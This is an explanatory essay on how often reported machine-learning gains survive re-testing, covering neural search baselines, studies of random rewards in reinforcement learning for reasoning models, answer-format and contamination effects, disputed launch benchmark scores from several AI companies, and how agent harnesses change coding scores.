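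In December 2019, a year after his first article, Lin used another article in the same newsletter, *The neural hype, justified!*, to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs". He withdrew his doubt that neural networks could improve search without vast records of user behavior, but his findings about the earlier models still stand. A 2020 follow-up study, which Lin also co-wrote, tested a wider set of pre-BERT models with completely different code, and most of them again failed to beat well-tuned keyword search. The 2018 evidence was sound, but anyone who concluded from it that neural search was a dead end would have been wrong within weeks.

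Lin and colleagues also describe experiments that tested whether BERT succeeded by matching documents to queries by meaning, not just by shared words, as researchers had long hoped neural networks would. In one test, an experimenter removed every sentence that contained a word from the query. BERT's score fell to 0.3101 but stayed significantly above that experiment's keyword baseline of 0.2903. For the query "international art crime", BERT picked out a sentence about armed robbers taking Renaissance paintings from a gallery in Zurich. So matching by meaning accounts for at least part of the gain.

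Training data also had a large effect. The versions of Birch below learned only a few weights for combining scores from Robust04's own relevance judgments.

| Data used to train BERT for search | Average precision on Robust04 |
|---|---|
| None (keyword baseline, without BERT) | 0.2903 |
| Web passages | 0.3028 |
| Tweets | 0.3435 |
| Web passages, then tweets | 0.3697 |

Web passages alone gave a gain of only 0.0125, partly because they were much longer than a sentence and Birch processes news articles one sentence at a time. Cutting the passages to sentence length raised the score to 0.3300. If Birch's developers had stopped after the first attempt, BERT might have seemed to offer little on this collection, as other neural models had.

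### Which results get re-run

We can't use these cases to estimate what share of machine-learning gains are false, because nobody chose them at random. Researchers are more likely to re-run experiments in a field they already suspect, and finding that most methods perform similarly makes a more interesting paper than finding that the published numbers were right. Musgrave and colleagues list similar critiques of work on network pruning, recommender systems and image generators, but such a list omits fields where a re-run would have found nothing wrong. Confirmations can also be hard to find. Lin and colleagues, for example, cite a tweet for the early confirmation of BERT's search results.

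The computation required also limits which gains get re-run. Melis and colleagues could do thousands of training runs because their datasets were small. They warn that the same care would take substantially more computation in machine translation, where they see little reason to expect evaluation to be more reliable. The re-runs therefore come mostly from small, public, heavily used tests, where researchers copy baselines from earlier papers and have had years to fit their methods to the test data. Gains on large private datasets may hold up better or worse, and outsiders can't easily check.

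The surveys of search papers have less of this problem because they included every paper that met stated criteria. Yang and colleagues' figure of one third is a reasonable estimate of how often papers on Robust04 used a weak baseline. It does not measure how often the gains were false, since a method that beats a weak baseline can also improve a strong one, as DRMM did. The figure also covers only one collection in one field. Such surveys are rare. Six years after Armstrong's, Kharazmi and colleagues checked the 76 papers that had cited it and found no other study of how strong researchers' baselines were.

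## Whether gains credited to new training methods for language models survived re-testing

In 2025, researchers re-tested a newer set of claims, about methods for training language models to reason. Most of these methods use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better solutions more likely. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular version, the strength of the push depends on how a solution compares with the others in its group:

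push = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then pushes each right solution up by 1.73 units and each wrong one down by 0.58.

A typical paper tests a model before and after training it with a new method, and credits the method with the difference in score. The training changes the model's weights, but the score may have risen because of luck, because the model was badly tested beforehand, or because it learned something other than reasoning.

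### Thirty questions and a random seed

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) first measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They gave three mathematics tests to nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. One test was the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. It has only 30 questions, so each is worth about 3.3 percentage points.

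They ran each model 20 times, changing only the seed, which here controls the randomness in the model's answers. They reported a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points, although in their later results it is mostly between 2 and 7 points on this test. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is a problem for a paper that reports one run before training and one after, because the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, or two questions, even if the training did nothing.

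Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, also moved some scores by up to 15 points. One model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Two testing frameworks gave one model identical scores but gave another model scores 4.5 points apart. Models scored lower when the tester cut their answers short or left out the chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message, although some models without chat training scored higher without the template.

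Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models on one type of machine, with sampling settings tuned for each model. They averaged ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones, including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each cell below gives the score before and after reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
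| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 | 64.3 → 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points that the Open-RS developers had reported on several tests disappeared on re-testing. DeepScaleR's gains held up on both years of the AIME, and its lead of 8.3 points on the 2024 test is about three times its standard error. The paper's opening chart suggests that all such gains fall within the starting model's normal spread, but it shows the spread of single runs, which are less precise than the ten-run averages used to measure the gains.

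The paper's summary calls the gains from reinforcement learning modest. That fits most of the methods applied to DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned from a larger model's reasoning. It fits Alibaba's open Qwen models less well, since their MATH-500 scores rose by 12 to 19 points in the table. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that Qwen's own version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tuned to follow instructions, reached 82.9 on MATH-500 without these methods. But it scored only 15.7 on the 2024 AIME, below both LIMR and Oat-Zero.

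The 2025 AIME is a useful check because its questions are newer. LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on the 2024 test and almost nothing on the 2025 test, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpreted as overfitting. But the 2025 questions were harder for these models, so a small real gain would be difficult to see. Open-Reasoner-Zero gained about 16 points on both tests.

Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, held up better in the re-test. OpenThinker, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, scored 30.5 on the 2024 AIME, up from 12.3 for its starting model, and 26.0 on the 2025 AIME, up from 7.3.

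### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the useful information from the reward. They used GRPO with several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before the training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
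| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding a Qwen model's answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain in mathematics that came from rewarding correct answers. Meta's Llama models and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse. Many papers had tested new training methods only on Qwen models, which seemed to improve with almost any reward, so Shao and colleagues urged researchers to test other model families too.

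In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including an early version of this one. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official figure or with the score in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the papers the untrained model's score was much too low, and in several the trained model scored below a properly tested untrained one. The three writers suspected that answer formats, sampling settings and length limits caused the low scores.

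For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the re-tested starting score was 64.3%, not 49.4%. From that baseline, training on correct answers gained 14.2 points instead of 29.1, and the coin toss gained 6.5 instead of 21.4. Another of the seven papers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version on a single example and, according to Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. The re-tested starting score was 51.7%, which would cut the gain from 37.6 points to about 22.

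These smaller gains are estimates, because the "before" and "after" scores now come from different setups. The better setup might have raised the trained model's score too, but Chandak and colleagues did not run the trained models. They also concede that some official scores used worked examples in the prompt, which the papers did not use. Their essay shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not how large the true gains were.

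### What the random rewards brought out

A poor prompt explains much of the low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given meaningless placeholder text with the question inserted. Without any training, the model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with this prompt than with Qwen's default prompt. That is only 2 points less than the gain from random rewards, so the untrained model could already solve most of the additional problems. The result doesn't show whether the model reasoned its way to those answers or remembered them.

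Shao and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

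They tested this explanation by making the model begin every answer by saying it would use Python, which raised its score by 15 points. The same opening cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. But when they withheld rewards from answers containing Python, training on wrong answers still improved Qwen's score on MATH-500, so Python use can't be the whole explanation.

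Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because GRPO limits how far each update can go, a rule known as clipping. Without this limit, random pushes up and down should cancel out. With a typical limit of 20%, once a word's probability has risen by more than 20%, further pushes up stop counting and only pushes down remain. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only pushes up remain. A word that starts with a probability of 0.85 can never reach the upper limit, because that would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. It can still fall below the lower limit and be pushed back up, so on average the rule favors words that the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gain no longer appeared reliably. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options, where GRPO drifted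 toward the option that was more likely at the start.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that the training mostly brought out what the model had memorized. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly. It completed none of the questions from LiveMathBench, a newer test.

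Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Training on correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best. The completion test is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memorization caused the earlier gains, because long random sums differ from competition problems in other ways, and the reward gave partial credit for close answers.

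Random rewards have since helped in cases that are harder to explain by memorization. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reported gains on some Llama models and on QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn anything from, and proposed that the gains depend on the model's strength instead. A strong model writes few wrong solutions, so random rewards go to few of them.

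Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested correct and random rewards on an OLMo model at different points in its training, using synthetic arithmetic problems. Early in training, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still did not. Random rewards began to produce large gains only in mid-training, when the developers had switched from mostly web text to a selected mixture with more task-focused data.

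They also trained two versions of the model, from just before and just after that switch, on the same solutions with the same random rewards. In one set of 16 runs, the older version never finished above 9.5%, while the newer one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run. Both versions had the same wrong solutions rewarded by accident, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference.

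The best run gives too favorable a picture of random rewards, though. The newer version's average gain in that set was only 4.5 points, and picking out the best run requires the correct answers. The result does weaken the claim that leaked test questions explain everything, since these problems were synthetic, but mid-training may still have given the model practice on similar problems.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checking, still considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. The explanations are also compatible. Qwen could have learned both a useful habit and some of the answers from its training data, and an awkward prompt could have hidden both until further training made them more likely to appear.

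In the original study, training with uninformative rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2025 AIME by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, so the largest gain was little more than one question. Correct rewards did clearly better. When Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, they added to their summary that large gains from random rewards on Qwen need not "reflect genuine capability improvements".

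### When the answer moves into a box

Developers often report that training on mathematics also improves scores on general tests such as MMLU, and take this as evidence that reasoning skills transfer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found another cause. Training on mathematics teaches models to put their answers in LaTeX's `\boxed{}`, where many scoring programs look first.

In one example, a model gives the correct answer, B, in an ordinary sentence before training and in a box afterward. A program that reads only boxes marks the first answer wrong and the second right. Across 500 science questions, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points. Lyu's own program, which looks for a stated answer in the box or in the text, measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs.

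Lyu repeated this with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after training, on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from the format. When language models read a sample of the answers instead, that share was 77%.

The result depends heavily on the scoring program and the model. With one public program that also looks for letters in the text, the format share of the gain was 56%. On a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, the share was about 2%, so nearly all of the gain was in the answers. Before that run, Lyu had said that a share below 40% would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Lyu used new prompts and did not recalculate any published score.

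Putting the final answer in a box does not explain most gains in mathematics under Lyu's prompts. On MATH-500 and a set of grade-school problems, the untrained and trained models both boxed about 96% of their readable answers, and scoring by programs that read the box showed almost no gain from formatting.

### Giving older models the same practice

A model can also practice for a test during its main training, before anyone applies a new method to it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how this affects comparisons between older and newer models. They define training on the test task as using knowledge of the test when preparing the training data, for example by including many multiple-choice questions. They distinguish this from contamination and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

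They tested 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They split the models at November 2023, because around then developers began to describe training practices of this kind. To compare models trained with the same amount of computation, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computation used in training, c is the amount above which models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. α measures how quickly accuracy rises with computation after that point. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

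The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data before testing it again. For MMLU, the data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was small and no longer statistically significant. When the researchers gave this training to only some of the older models, those models gained a similar lead over the other older models, and the lead disappeared once all of them had received the training.

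Leaked answers probably weren't the main cause of newer models' advantage. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage when scoring compared the probabilities a model assigned to each complete answer. An advantage appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with a letter for each option. If newer models had memorized the answers, we would expect some advantage in the original format too.

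The study undermines the idea that developers had found a much more efficient way to turn computation into general ability. It doesn't show that newer models were no better than older ones, because it compares them at equal computation, and accuracy still rose with computation after the extra practice. A model that has already practiced is also more useful to ordinary users, who don't retrain a model before asking it a question.

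### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, then runs tests on the fixed code. OpenAI released the 500-task benchmark in 2024, after engineers removed faulty tasks from an earlier version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures.

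OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for repairs to additional faults that the description left out.

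If nobody could solve those 82 tasks from the description alone, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, 2.7 points above the record. This limit is rough because OpenAI described some of the flawed tasks as extremely difficult rather than impossible, and did not audit the other 362.

The tasks also come from popular public code, which model developers often use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some original fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and the exact code change when given only the task's ID.

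The flawed tests understate models' ability, while remembered repairs inflate their scores. OpenAI's evidence doesn't quite support its conclusion that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software work. It published striking examples but didn't estimate how many points memory had added. Outsiders can't easily make that estimate because, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests, and the data itself is not public.

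OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning showed that models had memorized some of its material too, but less, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Skill, format and answers

A gain from better data is a real gain, since the data shapes the model's weights. How far it extends to other tasks depends on whether the model learned a skill, a format or the test's answers.

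A model that has memorized the answers loses its advantage on new questions. Given shortened questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of those from MATH-500 but none from LiveMathBench. Wu and colleagues also found Qwen models strong on recent problems that the models could not complete from memory, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have learned more than answers.

A model that has learned a format keeps its advantage on new questions in that format. The advantage shrinks when the scoring program accepts answers written in other ways, as in Lyu's study, or when the competing models get the same practice. Learning a format can still be useful, because software that uses a model often needs its answers in a fixed form, but reporting it as a 20-point gain on a science test would be misleading.

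A model that has gained a skill should show it on new questions and when its answers are graded fairly. The gains of DeepScaleR, Open-Reasoner-Zero and OpenThinker on the 2025 AIME meet that standard better than most, although the test is short and covers only competition mathematics.

Some knowledge is hard to classify. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a web framework, had added this setting around version 4.1. This gave it part of the answer, but a programmer who knew Django well might have remembered the same thing. The knowledge would also be useful in other work with Django, though not with a company's private code.

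## Disputes over the numbers announced at model launches

Researchers could re-test those training methods because the models were open. When a company launches a commercial model, it usually publishes the first scores itself, and the comparison with competitors is part of the advertising. The argument about Gemini and GPT-4 on MMLU was an early example. In later disputes, the compared scores differed in number of attempts, amount of computation, model version or tasks included.

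### Sixty-four attempts against one

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. In *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI announced that the model had scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition held only a week earlier. xAI labeled the score "cons@64", short for consensus of 64, which means that the model answered each question 64 times and only its most common answer counted.

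The competitor in the dispute was o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It had scored 86.7% at its high effort setting in tests by *MathArena* (2025), a project that runs models on new mathematics competitions. MathArena runs each question four times and averages the results, rather than taking a vote, to estimate how often a single attempt succeeds. xAI's chart also gave single-attempt scores for its own models, and Data Phoenix reports them.

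| Model | One attempt | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.7 | not in xAI's chart |

With one attempt each, Grok 3 scored 9.4 points below o3-mini, and Grok 3 mini scored 4.7 points below it. But Grok 3's consensus score was 6.6 points, or two questions, higher than o3-mini's single-attempt score.

Voting helps most when a model is often right but inconsistent. If it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and many different wrong answers the rest of the time, the correct answer will nearly always win the vote. Consensus voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and about 9 to Grok 3 mini's, which reversed their order. Because the gain varies between models, we can't work out o3-mini's consensus score by adding a fixed number of points.

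OpenAI and xAI argued publicly about xAI's comparison, and LatestLY (2025) collected the posts. Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating and wrote that o3-mini was "better in every eval". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "We just used the same method you guys used." OpenAI had also mixed single-attempt and 64-attempt scores in a chart. But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI gave the 64 attempts to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with one. xAI's comparison gave the advantage to its new model.

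Power's accusation also went too far. xAI had published the less flattering scores, and they seem to have been accurate, since MathArena later measured 81.7% for Grok 3 Mini. On another competition, HMMT, MathArena measured 74.2% for Grok 3 Mini and 67.5% for o3-mini, although each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. xAI was still training its models at launch, so MathArena may have tested a better version.

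A model can use different amounts of computation in "one attempt". On the same AIME questions, o3-mini scored 48.3% at low effort, 76.7% at medium and 86.7% at high, all without voting across attempts. MathArena paid an average of $1.92 per competition to run it at high effort and $0.34 at low effort. Grok 3 Mini cost $0.32 at high effort. So o3-mini scores higher when both models run at their highest setting, but Grok 3 Mini scores 33 points higher when both cost about the same. Prices also depend on what companies choose to charge, so they are only a rough guide to computation.

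### A record that outsiders could not reproduce

OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20, 2024, about four months before releasing it, and announced a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, according to The Decoder. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, Dataconomy (2025) reports.

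OpenAI had given part of the explanation at the start, when Mark Chen, its research chief, said that o3 exceeded 25% with "aggressive" settings for test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, and Epoch AI noted that its own result matched it. The closest like-for-like comparison is therefore about 10% in December and about 10% in April, which suggests that the released model was roughly as good as the earlier one under ordinary conditions.

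The other 15 points are hard to explain. OpenAI may have used more computation, given the model tools, taken a majority vote or run a different version of o3. If the weights were different, part of the gap came from the model itself. OpenAI didn't publish enough detail to separate these causes, and outsiders had no public way to run o3 at the level that produced the record.

A customer choosing a product in April needed the lower figure. The higher figure was useful to people who wanted to know what such a model could do with a very large budget, but only if they knew the size of that budget.

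OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, which made people more suspicious. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that its contract barred it from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. This was a good reason to ask what OpenAI had seen of the test. But seeing the problems doesn't explain the gap between the two scores very well, because a model trained on them would probably have kept that advantage when OpenAI released it.

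### A ranking that belonged to another model

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, caused a dispute about the model itself. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win this share of their contests:

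expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Meta had tuned the "experimental chat version" for conversation, and it was different from the Maverick that people could download. LMArena later called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

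LMArena added the downloadable model a few days later, which allowed a like-for-like comparison. According to a post on X included in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it ranked 32nd, below several older models. A reader who chose Maverick because of the 1417 score would have downloaded a model that people liked much less.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta didn't tell readers that the score belonged to a model they couldn't get. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer.

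### Picking the best of many variants

Testing many versions can also inflate a rating by luck, as in the earlier example of twenty useless changes. In private testing on LMArena, a developer submits unreleased versions under code names, sees how they do and decides which result to make public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena by Singh, Nan and colleagues, identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested there before it released Llama 4.

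Suppose a company submits several equally good variants and each receives about 1,200 votes against opponents of similar strength. Chance will typically move each variant's share of wins by 1.4 percentage points, or about 10 rating points. If the company publishes only the highest rating, that rating will exceed the true one by the same amount on average.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best rating (points) |
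|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |

With 27 variants, the company gains 20 points without improving anything. By the formula above, a model with a real 20-point lead would win 53% of its contests, so the bonus is small, but it could easily change the order of models with similar scores. A competitor that submitted one equally good model would get no bonus.

The remedy is the same as for tuning: choose the variant with one set of votes and rate it with a new set.

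Real variants also differ, so choosing the one that voters like best brings a real gain with those voters. This probably accounts for the larger part of Maverick's gain, since Meta had tuned the ranked version to please them. The gain would persist with new votes and disappear only when LMArena tested the model that Meta had released.

### Four coding scores in September 2026

In early September 2026, four companies launched models within about a week and published scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark for agents. Marie (2026) compared the announcements in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*.

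| Company | Model | Announced DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 67.4% |

Each company ran its own model in its own way, and the announcements left out much of the detail about harnesses, prompts and tools. The four figures therefore do not establish that Meta had the best coding model or that Anthropic was well behind, and there is no like-for-like result to compare them with.

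The companies also took many of their competitors' scores from other sources. Google and Meta stated in their methodology notes that their DeepSWE figures for other companies' models came from a public leaderboard. OpenAI seems to have copied figures too. Marie noticed that OpenAI's table repeats four of Anthropic's scores on another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in the same row as a score from Google. Its 67.4% for Fable 5.1 also matches Anthropic's figure.

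Marie objects to comparing the new model's best score with an old score or one from a weaker setup. Marie doesn't object to copying scores as such, since quoting a published score can be fairer than running a competitor's model badly.

Some older models appeared in more than one announcement, which shows how much the scores could vary.

| Test | Model | Score in Anthropic's table | Score in Meta's table |
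|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on AutomationBench are 27 points apart, more than three times the gap between the highest and lowest launch figures on DeepSWE. The tests are different, so DeepSWE scores may be less sensitive to setup, but Muse Spark's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 is weak evidence that it is the better model when nobody has run both in the same setup. Marie suggests that the companies used different test revisions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules, or some combination of these.

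Opus 5 leads Sol by 7.3 points in one AutomationBench column and 3.6 in the other. This fits Hardt's observation that rankings often stay the same after changes that make the scores incomparable, although one pair of models is very little evidence.

### Twenty-three missing tasks

Some differences between setups hardly matter, even though they look suspicious. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, as it had for o3 and o4-mini. A company could in principle raise its score by leaving out the tasks its model fails.

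The possible effect is easy to calculate. Leaving out 23 of 500 tasks changes the score by

(23/500) × (score on the tasks kept − score on the tasks left out)

Suppose a model solves 75% of the 477 tasks. Its score on the full test would be about 71.6% if it failed all 23 missing tasks, 73.9% if it solved half of them, and 76.2% if it solved them all.

Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks out of its own tests because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some need network access, for example, and others need incompatible software versions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates the effect of leaving them out. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on a public leaderboard that uses all 500 tasks, and would have scored 59.8% without those 16. The difference could be at most 3.2 points, for example if a model solved every other task and none of the 16. That is unlikely, since at least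 one run on the leaderboard had solved 11 of them.

This estimate applies to Epoch AI's 16 tasks, not to OpenAI's 23, which may be harder. But leaving out tasks that didn't run was common. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks, and later fixed the problems and used all 500. Leaving out OpenAI's 23 tasks could matter if two models were half a point apart, but it couldn't explain a 5-point lead, because failing all of them would lower a model's score by at most 4.6 points.

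### Carelessness or selection

In the disputes over Grok 3, o3 and Llama 4, the contested figure favored the company that announced it. Public disputes are a biased sample, because competitors and users rarely complain when a company makes its own model look worse than it is. We would therefore see much the same pattern even without selective reporting.

Companies also tend to test their own models most carefully, which produces errors in their favor even without bad faith. But competitors don't always get worse treatment in the September tables. Meta's score for Opus 5 was lower than Anthropic's on OSWorld 2.0 and almost twice Anthropic's on AutomationBench.

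Companies can also choose which tests to show and which competitors to include. After the Grok 3 launch event, Nathan Lambert complained in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* that xAI had shown only four evaluations, while comparable models had been released with ten to twenty. He still thought Grok 3 was one of the best models available. xAI's written announcement was more complete. It compared the versions without reasoning on eight tests, including one on factual questions where Google's Gemini 2.0 led by 44.3% to 43.6%.

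The choice of competitor mattered when Anthropic launched Claude 3 in 2024. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* found that GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. The article still rated Claude slightly better, based on its author's experience, so the flattering comparison led to roughly the right conclusion.

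It is more informative to ask whether the company had a comparable figure and how it presented that figure. xAI included single-attempt scores in its chart, though its text led with the consensus score. OpenAI published a lower FrontierMath score alongside its record score. Google and Meta named the sources of their competitors' DeepSWE scores in September. From these disclosures, a careful reader could see at least part of the problem, but only by knowing what "cons@64" meant or opening a separate methodology page.

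Meta's conduct with Llama 4 is harder to excuse because it could have asked LMArena to rate the downloadable model before the launch, but instead advertised the rating of a version tuned for the voters. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted to the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and had many other complaints about Meta's AI work, but his account on this point matches LMArena's findings.

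## How much of an agent's score comes from the harness

To measure how much of a coding score comes from the harness, a tester has to run the same model on the same tasks in several harnesses. Launch tables can't show this. Many research groups ran such tests in 2026, with conflicting results. Some saw the same model's score differ by 10 to 30 points between harnesses, while others found that the harness explained less than 1% of the variation in their results.

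Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the Harness Card, cite a similar gap on SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* is the most carefully planned of these experiments. Jason Starace registered predictions before collecting the data, then gave five commercial models 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three harnesses. The first, ReAct, was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a complete plan before starting. On the harder questions,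 Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

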